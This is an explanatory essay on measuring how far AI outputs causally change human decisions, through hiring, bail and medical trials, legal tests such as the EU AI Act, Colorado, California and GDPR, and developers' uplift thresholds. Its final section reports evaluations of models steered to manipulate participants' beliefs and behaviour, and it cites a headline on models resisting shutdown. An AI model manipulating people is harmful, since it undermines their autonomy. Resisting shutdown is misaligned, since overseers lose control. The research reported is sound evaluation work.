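# Measuring an AI System's Influence on a Final Decision

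## What it means for an AI to influence a decision

Judges, doctors, lenders and recruiters often make decisions with the help of an AI system. The system produces an AI output, such as a score, ranking, recommendation, summary or shortlist. A person then makes the final decision, which settles the matter for those affected. Whether a system influences people in this way matters because some laws, and some AI developers' own risk frameworks, attach duties to systems that do.

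An AI system's output has a causal influence on a decision if the person would have decided differently without seeing it, or after seeing something else in its place. Over many cases, an organisation can measure how far the output shifts decisions on average. For a single case, the data usually support only bounds, meaning a lowest and a highest probability that the output made the difference.

### Two potential decisions

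Statisticians approach such questions with potential outcomes, the results that the same case would have under each condition being compared. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI advice. For each case, D(1) is the decision the person would make if shown the AI output, and D(0) is the decision the same person would make without it. The output influenced the decision if D(1) and D(0) differ, but not if they are the same, even if the person read it carefully.

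Once a recruiter has seen an AI's recommendation to interview an applicant and made a decision, nobody can observe what the same recruiter would have done with the same application and no recommendation. Holland (1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* and described two ways around it.

One way to measure an AI system's influence on a decision is to test the same decision-maker with and without it, as people test a light switch by turning it on and off. This works if the decision-maker responds the same way whenever the trial takes place, and if the earlier trial doesn't affect the later one. A lamp usually meets both requirements. A recruiter who judges the same application twice remembers it, and may want to look consistent. Software that an engineer can reset to its starting state comes closer to meeting the requirements.

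The other way is to measure the average influence over many cases instead of the influence in a single case. The average difference between D(1) and D(0) equals the difference between their averages, and those averages can come from different cases. An organisation can therefore show the output in some cases, hide it in others and compare the two groups. The comparison is sound if the groups are alike to begin with, and assigning cases at random makes them alike apart from chance.

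### A hiring example

An employer receives 4,000 applications. An AI tool passes 1,000 of them to a recruiter and recommends whether to interview each applicant. The recruiter makes the final decision. The employer hides the recommendation in randomly chosen cases. The recruiter's decision matches the recommendation in 90% of cases where it is shown and 84% of cases where it is hidden. For simplicity, we assume that both rates would hold exactly across all 1,000 applications.

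A human decision at this stage is common. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said in one survey that they do not reject applicants without human review. The recruiter never sees the 3,000 applications that the filter held back, and neither rate covers them.

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI output, whatever caused the match. In the example it is 90%, but the recruiter would have agreed with the tool 84% of the time without seeing its recommendation, presumably because both use similar criteria to assess the same applications. Showing the recommendation adds 6 percentage points, a net gain of 60 matches in 1,000 applications.

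### Agreement without influence

An AI system's advice can closely match people's decisions without influencing them. Watson for Oncology was an IBM system that suggested cancer treatments, and its early evaluations compared its suggestions with what doctors chose independently. The ASCO Post's *IBM Watson for Oncology Platform Shows High Degree of Concordance* (2016) reported a double-blinded study in which 90% of the options that the system recommended or offered for consideration matched those of a hospital's tumour board. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, breast cancer experts working without the system chose its recommended option in 175 of 223 cases (78.5%). These doctors had not seen the system's advice, so it could not have influenced them. The figures are evidence that the system reasoned somewhat like a specialist, but they do not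 show how its advice would affect specialists who read it.

Two field trials with judges show that the level of agreement is only loosely related to the amount of influence. Both tested the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk that an arrested person will miss court or offend again and includes a recommendation on bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received the assessment in a random subset of cases. Based on the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the judge's decisions agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the assessment and 75.5% with it, a rise of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0.

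Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The Utah judges were much harsher than the tool's recommendations and often imposed cash bail where it recommended release. Their figures imply agreement of about 42% without the assessment and 48% with it. The shift was about 6 points in both Utah and Wisconsin, much the same as in the hiring example, where agreement is 90%. Someone who compared only the agreement rates would wrongly conclude that the tool had far more influence in Wisconsin.

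*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that studies typically measure people's reliance on AI as "advice acceptance", meaning whether the AI's advice appears in the person's final answer. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a person's own first decision already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply held the same view. Most of the 900 matches in the hiring example are of this kind.

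### Accuracy and improvement

A tool's accuracy is how often its recommendations are right by some standard. It is a property of the tool alone, so we can't infer from it how much the tool influences decisions. An excellent tool changes no decisions if the recruiter would reach the same conclusions without it or never looks at its recommendations, and a poor tool can change many if the recruiter defers to it.

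A tool can also influence people's decisions without helping them decide better than they would alone. In Dane County, the assessment brought the judge's decisions closer to its recommendations but left the judge's error rate unchanged. (An error here means requiring cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble without it, or releasing without bail someone who would have caused trouble.) The assessment influenced the judge even though Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that it would have done worse than the judge if used alone.

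Influence is also easier to measure than improvement, because it requires only a record of decisions. Measuring improvement also requires knowing how the decisions turned out, and some outcomes can't be observed because of the decisions themselves. A court that imposes cash bail does not learn what the person would have done if released without it, and an employer does not learn how a rejected applicant would have performed. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can still recover the difference between judges' error rates with and without the tool, but not either error rate on its own.

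### Influence compared with what?

So far the alternative has been a decision with no AI output, but other alternatives are possible, and the size of the influence depends on which one is chosen. Holland insists that an effect is always relative to some other cause. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) uses the example of aspirin, whose effect has no meaning until one states the dose, the duration and what the patient would take otherwise. For AI, the alternative is called the comparison condition, and it is usually no output, a different output, or a human doing the same step.

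A claim about an AI system's influence on a decision is incomplete unless it says whether the comparison is with no output or with a different output. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) separates the two by defining three potential decisions in each case, one for a recommendation in favour, one for a recommendation against and one for no recommendation. For example, a recruiter might interview an applicant if the tool advised it or gave no advice, but reject the same applicant if the tool advised against an interview. The advice to interview then changes the decision relative to the opposite advice, but not relative to no advice.

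An experiment on résumé screening puts numbers on this. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people recruited online to pick three of five candidates for a job. Four of the five were about equally qualified, two of them White and two of them Asian, Black or Hispanic, so an attentive participant had to favour one side by two to one. Participants saw no recommendations, even-handed ones, or ones that the researchers had tilted by race. For high-status jobs, participants favoured the White candidates 49% of the time without AI and 90% of the time when the tool recommended only White candidates. The results for low-status jobs show how much hangs on the comparison condition:

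| Tilt of the tool's recommendations (low-status jobs) | Participants who favoured White candidates | Change from no output (41.4%) | Change from even-handed output (53.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against White candidates | 13.8% | −27.6 points* | −39.9 points* |
| Moderately against White candidates | 22.7% | −18.7 points | −31.0 points* |
| Moderately towards White candidates | 70.4% | +29.0 points* | +16.7 points |
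| Strongly towards White candidates | 84.8% | +43.4 points* | +31.1 points* |

*Statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All shares are estimates from the statistical model that Wilson and colleagues fitted.*

Whether the two moderately biased tools had a significant effect depends on the baseline. The tool that leaned towards White candidates had a significant effect compared with no output, but not compared with even-handed output. The reverse was true for the tool that leaned the other way. Some of this may be noise, since the results with no output and with even-handed output did not differ significantly. The trial without AI also always came first, so practice may explain part of any difference from it. The participants were not working recruiters, so the effect sizes may not apply to a real hiring department.

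The third kind of comparison fits cases where the AI has taken over a person's task. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent or with a human recruiter. Human recruiters then assessed all the interviews and made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. This difference is the influence of an AI interviewer relative to a human one. Hiding the AI's output would have made little sense, because the recruiters would have had no interview to assess.

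The right comparison depends on what someone wants to know. An employer considering switching off its tool needs to compare the tool's output with no output, while one choosing between two vendors needs to compare one vendor's output with the other's. When a legal duty is at stake, the comparison has to follow the wording of the law.

The comparison condition also needs a fuller description than its label. *Causal Inference* warns about treatments that come in several versions, and a recommendation can be hidden in more than one way. The employer can remove it without comment, or leave a box marked "unavailable" that makes the recruiter wonder why. The textbook also warns about interference, where what happens in one case affects another. A recruiter who has read hundreds of recommendations may learn what the tool tends to recommend and apply that to applications where the recommendation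 is hidden. The 84% would then already include some of the tool's influence, and the 6 points would be too low. To limit such spillovers, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests.

Measuring influence also requires defining the decision. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* notes that a yes-or-no record leaves out things like effort and timing. If the recommendation leads the recruiter to interview the same people but prepare less for some of them, a measure based only on interview invitations will show no influence.

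### Changes that cancel out

Many individual decisions can change while their average stays the same. *Causal Inference* illustrates this with an invented family of 20 Greek gods and heroes. Ten would die if they all received a heart transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the transplant's average effect is zero. But it would change the outcome for 12 of them, killing six who would otherwise have lived and saving six who would otherwise have died.

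Similarly, in Dane County the tool made the judge harsher with some people and more lenient with others, and the two effects nearly cancelled in the overall rate. The judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the assessment and 25.6% with it. According to the counts in the preprint, when the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the assessment and 52% with it. When the tool recommended release without bail, the judge imposed bail in 15% of cases without the assessment and 11% with it.

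The agreement rate captures this kind of movement because it counts every change towards the tool's advice, whether harsh or lenient. But it shows only the net change, and people can also move away from advice. A recruiter who distrusts the tool may look harder at an applicant it advises against, and find a reason to interview. In the hiring example, the rise from 84% to 90% could mean that 60 decisions moved towards the tool and none moved away, or that 100 moved towards it and 40 moved away.

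The two possibilities differ in the share of decisions changed, which is the share of cases whose final decision would have been different under the comparison condition. When the comparison is no output, this is the share of cases in which D(1) and D(0) differ. It is 6% if 60 decisions changed and 14% if 140 did. A larger trial of the same design would make the two agreement rates more precise but would not show which possibility had occurred, because that requires seeing both D(1) and D(0) for the same applicant. The agreement rates only place the share of decisions changed within a range whose lower end is 6%. Similarly, if the recruiter turned down an applicant in line with the tool's advice, the 6-point average over 1,000 people does not show whether that applicant would have had an interview if the recruiter had never seen the advice.

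## What laws require to be shown

Laws differ in how they define an AI system's influence on a decision. The EU's AI Act and a Colorado statute both use the phrase "materially influence". California's test is whether a system replaces human decision-making, and the EU's Court of Justice has asked whether a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score. Material influence generally means influence large enough, as the relevant rule defines it, to trigger a legal duty.

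Restating one of these rules as a claim that could be true or false makes it easier to see whether a measurement would help under that rule. Some of the resulting claims are about what the developer built the system to do (intended purpose). Others are about how the person went about deciding (process) or whether the AI output changed the decision (actual effect). An experiment that hides a tool's recommendation in some cases measures only the actual effect.

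### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places extensive duties on "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists uses that normally make a system high-risk, in eight areas including education, policing and employment. The list includes recruiting and selecting people for jobs, so it covers the tool in the hiring example.

Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes such a system as one without "an impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making".

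Taken alone, the recital means that the decisions would have been the same without the system or, in the notation of potential decisions, that D(1) would equal D(0) in every case. An experiment could test this, and the 6-point rise in the hiring example would refute it.

To earn the exemption, the provider (the company that develops the system) must meet at least one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). Showing that the system has no effect is not enough. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat this list as exhaustive, with no separate assessment of whether the system poses a risk. According to the draft, a system that meets one of the conditions "typically" does not materially influence the outcome. The conditions therefore stand in for a lack of influence, and nobody has to measure the influence itself. The Commission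 published the draft for comment, so the final wording may differ.

All four conditions concern the task that the provider intends the system to perform. One practical reason is that a provider has to classify its system before putting it on the market, when there may be no real decisions to study. According to the European Commission, requiring human involvement does not by itself exempt a system, and such involvement matters only as evidence of what task the system performs.

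The first condition covers narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting school applications by the grade each child is applying for. In a visa office, a system could scan files, put documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It would not qualify if it hid documents, suggested next steps or labelled material "useful" or "less useful". The Commission reasons that such scores, rankings and labels involve a value judgment, which is likely to affect the assessment more broadly.

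The second condition covers systems that improve the result of a completed human activity, for example by polishing a text that someone has already drafted. The system may change the text, but the changes should not alter anyone's rights or legal or economic position. One could check this by comparing the person's finished decision with the version the system returns. The second condition is therefore close to a test of actual effect, although the legal question is still what the provider intends.

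Under the third condition, a system may look for patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. Three limits apply:

- A person must have completed the assessment before the system examines it.
- The system may only compare that assessment with earlier ones, and may not propose a new assessment using criteria inferred from them.
- A person must properly review any discrepancy before the original assessment changes.

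The exemption allows a system within these limits to influence people's decisions, provided that the influence passes through a proper human review. If a system flags 50 grades and the teacher corrects 30 of them after such a review, the system can still qualify despite its considerable effect.

The fourth condition covers preparatory tasks. Recital 53 gives indexing, searching, processing and linking as examples, and requires that the possible impact on the later assessment be "very low". The Commission's draft treats the task's role in the decision-making process and its proximity to the final human decision as decisive. For example, a system that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines can meet this condition, because it does not evaluate the case the officer is deciding.

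Under the draft, a system meant to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case can never count as preparatory. The Commission holds that such a system plays "a decisive role" in the assessment or decision. It bases this on the type of output without examining how people respond to it, so a recommendation that recruiters ignore would fall into the same category as one they always follow.

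A system that meets one of the four conditions is still high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. Predicting how well someone will do a job is profiling, but sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling.

The tool in the hiring example therefore does not perform a preparatory task, because it makes a specific recommendation about each applicant. It also profiles applicants, because it uses their personal data to evaluate their suitability. The tool would be high-risk even if a trial had found that the recruiter agreed with it in 84% of cases whether or not the recommendation was visible.

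The provider would gain little by splitting the tool into parts. One component might extract work histories from CVs, a second compare them with the job requirements and a third write the recommendation. The Commission treats components as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, and applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions. A procedural or preparatory component can keep its own exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. Engineers can investigate whether it feeds such an output by altering the component and running the chain again.

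Measurement could also weaken a provider's claim to the exemption, although evidence of no effect could not establish that claim. The Commission wants regulators and providers to interpret the four conditions narrowly, and in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome. If a provider calls its search tool preparatory, but a trial shows that changing the order of the results changes many decisions, a regulator would have good reason to doubt that the tool's possible impact is "very low".

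### Colorado's statute

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. A tool materially influences a decision if its output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor used in making the decision and also affects the outcome. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

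The second part seems to require an actual effect, meaning that the decision would have been different without the output. But under the statute, an output can affect the outcome "by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. A recommendation can change how a recruiter works through an application without changing the result. If the recruiter would have made the same decision anyway, the recommendation did not affect the outcome on a strict reading, but on a looser reading it did as long as the recruiter used it. The definition includes no comparison condition that would settle which reading applies.

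The strict reading would be hard to apply because the statute's main duties concern individual decisions. If a covered tool materially influences a decision against an applicant, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The applicant can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. Under the strict reading, an employer would need to know whether the recommendation changed the outcome for each rejected applicant, which can't be determined from the 6-point average.

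The statute also excludes some tools and tasks:

- A tool is outside the definition of automated decision-making technology if an individual uses it solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review.
- An action is not a consequential decision if the system only summarises, organises or presents information, and produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result.
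- A separate exclusion covers narrow procedural tasks and data processing.

The first exclusion depends on what the tool does, regardless of its effect. If a tool's summary leaves out an applicant's most relevant job, the applicant could miss out on an interview, but the statute does not appear to cover the tool.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's legislature authorised the attorney general to clarify what "material influence" means through presumptions, examples and objective indicators. A presumption removes the need to prove influence in each case, because the employer has to produce evidence to rebut the presumption.

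The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) put forward two possible standards in August. Both would presume material influence if (1) the tool produced something like a score, ranking or recommendation about the person, (2) the decision-maker reviewed that output, or someone used it to screen what the decision-maker saw, and (3) the decision was consistent with the output. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top of it.

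The two standards differed in how an employer could show that the output was only a trivial factor:

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a trivial factor | One with only a trifling, trivial or incidental impact on the outcome | One that is not a substantial factor in the decision |
| If other factors mattered more | This alone does not make the output trivial | The output may be trivial if independent factors played a significantly larger role |
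| Evidence against the presumption | The decision-maker recorded a judgment before the output was available, did not view it, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off; other evidence of independent judgment also counts | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that was consistent with the outcome, and had the authority and understanding to decide on that basis |

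According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), employers would find it easier to escape the law under Standard 2. Standard 1 is also closer to a test of actual effect. If a recruiter records a decision before seeing the recommendation, the employer has direct evidence of what the recruiter would have decided without it.

Evidence can satisfy Standard 2 without showing whether the tool changed the decision. Suppose the tool advises against interviewing an applicant with strong experience but few formal qualifications. The recruiter reads the whole application and rejects the applicant for lack of qualifications. The employer can show an independent review, a consistent reason and a recruiter with the necessary authority. But the same recruiter might have emphasised the applicant's experience if the tool had recommended an interview. The application could justify either decision, and a recommendation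 is most likely to change the outcome in close cases like this.

The presumption of influence covers many decisions that the tool did not change. In the hiring example, the August draft's presumption would apply to all 900 matches. When the employer hides the recommendation, the decision differs from it in only 160 cases per 1,000, so the tool can be responsible for at most 160 of the 900 matches.

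The department chose Standard 2 for its revised draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed that choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, but objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation.

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter, quotes the adopted text. Rule 6.2 presumes material influence if the tool produces an output such as a score or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". An employer can answer with evidence that the person deciding:

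- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct that review
- had the relevant expertise.

Evidence that the employer decided against the output also counts. According to Staney, a decision no longer has to agree with the output to trigger the presumption. If so, the presumption would cover all 1,000 decisions in the hiring example, and the employer could cite the 100 decisions that went against the tool's advice as evidence against the presumption.

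Rule 6.3 applies the presumption to a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply picks whoever the tool ranked first and considers no other information. In both cases, the result does not depend on whom the manager would have hired without the score.

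An employer preparing for these rules would therefore keep records of what recruiters read, how much time they had and what authority they held. A withholding trial, which hides the system's output at random, would be less directly useful. The statute requires an effect on the outcome, so an employer could argue that an average effect of zero is relevant. Crenshaw also describes the October draft as accepting "other contemporaneous evidence" against the presumption. But an average of zero would not show that a particular applicant's result was unaffected, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. An incidental benefit for the employer is that the presumption, as Staney quotes it, would not arise in cases where the trial hid the recommendation, because nobody would have reviewed the output before deciding.

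The rules are not yet in use. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) confirmed their adoption on 2 December, and Staney described them a day later as adopted but not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, and businesses have 60 days to correct a violation. A court order has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules in a case brought by the AI company xAI. xAI filed the case in April against the statute's predecessor, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

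### Describing the tool's role

If the statute covers a decision, the employer has to tell an unsuccessful applicant what role the tool played. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gives a sample explanation. In it, the employer states that it used an automated system to produce a score and gave that score the same weight as the scores from employees who interviewed the applicant.

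A score's weight in a formula is useful to know, but it does not measure the score's influence, which also depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose an employer adds an AI score and an interview score, each out of 100. If the finalists' AI scores all lie between 78 and 80 while their interview scores range from 40 to 95, the interview scores will determine almost the entire ranking. If the ranges are swapped, the AI scores will, even though the formula is the same.

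With a fixed formula, the employer can calculate the AI score's effect exactly by recalculating the ranking without it and counting how many people would have received a different decision. This requires no experiment, as long as the formula alone determines the decision and the interviewers do not see the AI score before giving their own. The employer cannot use this method when a recruiter weighs the evidence mentally, because there is no formula to recalculate.

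### California, New York City and EU data protection law

California's rules also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only if a system "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, told Colorado's rule-makers that their state's threshold was significantly lower than California's.

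In the hiring example, a recruiter who understands the recommendations, reads the applications and can overrule the tool would satisfy California's test for human involvement. The rules would then not cover the recommendations, even if they changed 140 of the 1,000 decisions. The rules are more likely to cover the filter, because nobody reviews the 3,000 applications it holds back. Similar facts about the reviewer matter in Colorado, but there the employer needs them to rebut a presumption that already applies.

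New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool meets this description if the employer does one of three things:

- relies solely on its output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including human judgment.

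Overruling comes closest of these to actual effect, because it implies that the final decision differs from the original conclusion. The rule about weight is harder to apply to a person's judgment. An employer can tell recruiters to treat a recommendation as one consideration among several, but this does not show how much weight they give the recommendation in practice.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A system can fall under this rule even when a human makes the final decision, because the Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that producing a score can itself be the automated decision.

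The case concerned a German credit agency that scored how likely a person was to repay a loan and gave the score to a lender. The Court held that Article 22 covers the agency's scoring if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led the lender to refuse the loan.

This test depends more than the others on how people use a score in practice. But a high rate of refusals after poor scores is only an agreement rate, and the judgment does not specify a percentage or a comparison condition. A company that could show it would make the same decisions without the score could reasonably argue that it does not draw strongly on the score.

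### The tests compared

The EU's draft guidelines are based on intended purpose and Colorado's rebuttal is based mainly on process, so neither requires an experiment. The table lists what must be true for each rule to cover a system or decision, and whether a measured average effect of zero would help the provider or employer avoid the duty.

| Legal test | What would have to be true | What it looks at | Would a measured effect of zero help? |
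|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | The system has a listed use, and either meets none of the four conditions or profiles people | Intended purpose | No |
| Colorado's statutory definition | The output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome | Process and actual effect | Possibly, but it would not settle individual cases |
| Colorado's adopted presumption | The employer reviewed the output and cannot produce enough evidence against the presumption | Mainly process | Not directly; most of the listed evidence concerns the human review |
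| California's rules | The business used the output to decide without qualifying human involvement | Process | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer relied solely on the output, gave it the most weight or used it to overrule other conclusions | Process, including the weight given to the output | Only as indirect evidence |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | The decision was solely automated, or the decision-maker drew strongly on an automated score | Process and actual use | Probably, though the Court set no threshold |

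## What AI developers' risk frameworks require, and how trials test it

Companies that develop the most capable AI models also set rules for themselves in risk frameworks, which list capability thresholds and the safeguards the company plans to apply once a model crosses one. Several of the thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. One of Google DeepMind's depends on whether a model can change what people believe and do. None of the three companies' thresholds uses the phrase "materially influence".

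Uplift is a difference between two conditions, like the 6 points in the hiring example, but measuring it also requires a standard of success.

### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A model crosses another threshold, for novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's footnote on "otherwise" gives the example of a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

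OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. OpenAI is replacing the framework, a decision that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August, after OpenAI found that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. In September OpenAI was still assessing Astra against the existing cyber threshold, which doesn't involve comparing people with and without the model because it describes what a model can do by itself.

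Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has uplift levels for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also has an exploratory level for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches this level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations that the company has identified, and if this could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

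| Threshold | What the model must add or change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Not stated in the threshold |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | A substitute for scarce specialists | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI: known biological and chemical threats | Meaningful assistance to novices | Tools available in 2021 |
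| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, "High" level | The equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | The same researchers in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind: cyberattacks | Enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation | Systematic and substantial change in beliefs and behaviour, adding expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

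Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion, and OpenAI dropped the one it had. OpenAI now handles persuasion outside its framework, through rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasons for removing the threshold unconvincing. OpenAI's old "Critical" threshold required content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action" on certain beliefs. That was a very high bar, but it specified an outcome (action) and roughly how many people had to be susceptible (almost everyone). Google DeepMind's wording specifies neither a size of change nor a share of people.

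### How the baseline changes the result

Suppose that 36% of novices complete a difficult task with a new model. With last year's model 30% would succeed, with today's web search 20%, and with only the tools of 2021 10%. (These numbers are invented.) The uplift from the new model is then:

| Comparison condition | Success without the new model | Uplift in percentage points | Uplift as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
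| Tools of 2021 | 10% | 26 | 3.6 times |
| Today's web search | 20% | 16 | 1.8 times |
| Last year's model | 30% | 6 | 1.2 times |

The same model could count as a large advance or a minor one, depending partly on whether a trial reports uplift in percentage points or as a ratio. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only 2 percentage points, so a report of "threefold uplift" means little without the two rates.

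OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's baselines keep the threshold fixed as AI improves. If each model were compared only with the one before it, a long series of 6-point steps could add up to a very large increase without any single model crossing the threshold. The drawback of these baselines is that trials have to recruit their control groups now, rather than in 2021. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and AI wrote many web pages. A control group with ordinary internet access therefore already has some help from AI, and a trial that uses one will tend to understate uplift relative to the framework's baseline.

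Google DeepMind uses the more recent baseline later, when it decides whether a model that has reached a misuse threshold is safe enough to release. It considers what other public models can already do, and reasons that if they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more adds little risk. In the invented example, the model might cross the threshold because of the 26 points, and the company might still release it because the release adds only 6 points.

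One argument for this is that a developer holding back alone may make little difference to the total risk. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them takes responsibility for the 26 points.

### A randomised trial of uplift

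*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of uplift in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI language models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together represented a longer piece of work with viruses. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core of that work.

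Only 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it did so. That is about four people against five, so the comparison was unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In a pooled analysis that they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI either lowering the success rate or more than doubling it.

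It is hard to say whether this amounts to "significant" help or "meaningful" assistance. Judged by the main outcome alone, it doesn't, but the evidence can't rule out a doubling, which some people might consider dangerous. The result also concerns models that are well over a year old, and AI capabilities have advanced a great deal since. Developers have usually released stronger models by the time researchers have recruited novices, run a laboratory for months and analysed the results.

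### Trials of persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion trials are quicker because a conversation takes minutes and a survey can record the result. When Google DeepMind introduced its manipulation level in September 2025, a representative said the company had developed new evaluations with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

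Google DeepMind (2026) described such an evaluation in March. The researchers first measured each participant's attitude to a topic, then randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions: a baseline without AI, a model instructed to use manipulative tactics ("explicit steering"), or a model given a position to promote but no such instructions ("non-explicit steering"). Afterwards they measured attitudes again and gave participants a task that showed whether their behaviour had changed.

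The study's three groups allow two comparisons. Comparing explicit steering with the baseline shows a manipulative model's influence relative to no AI, which is the comparison in Google DeepMind's framework. Comparing the two kinds of steering shows how much the manipulative instructions add to the influence a persuasive model would have without them.

The accompanying paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), covers 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, who discussed public policy, finance or health. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and between countries. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for health advice holds for investments. The frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well the model succeeded, so counting such tactics in transcripts is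 a poor substitute for measuring the effect on people.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are stronger evidence about behaviour than survey answers because participants give up money.

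Human canvassers are also a sensible baseline for a framework concerned with misuse. Someone who wanted to change many people's behaviour without generative AI could hire canvassers, so comparing the AI with no persuasion would count effects that people could already achieve without it. However, the ratio doesn't account for scale. A model can hold millions of conversations at once, far more than a canvasser can hold in a day. Even an AI that was only as persuasive as a canvasser could therefore add a great deal of expected harm if it made mass persuasion cheap.

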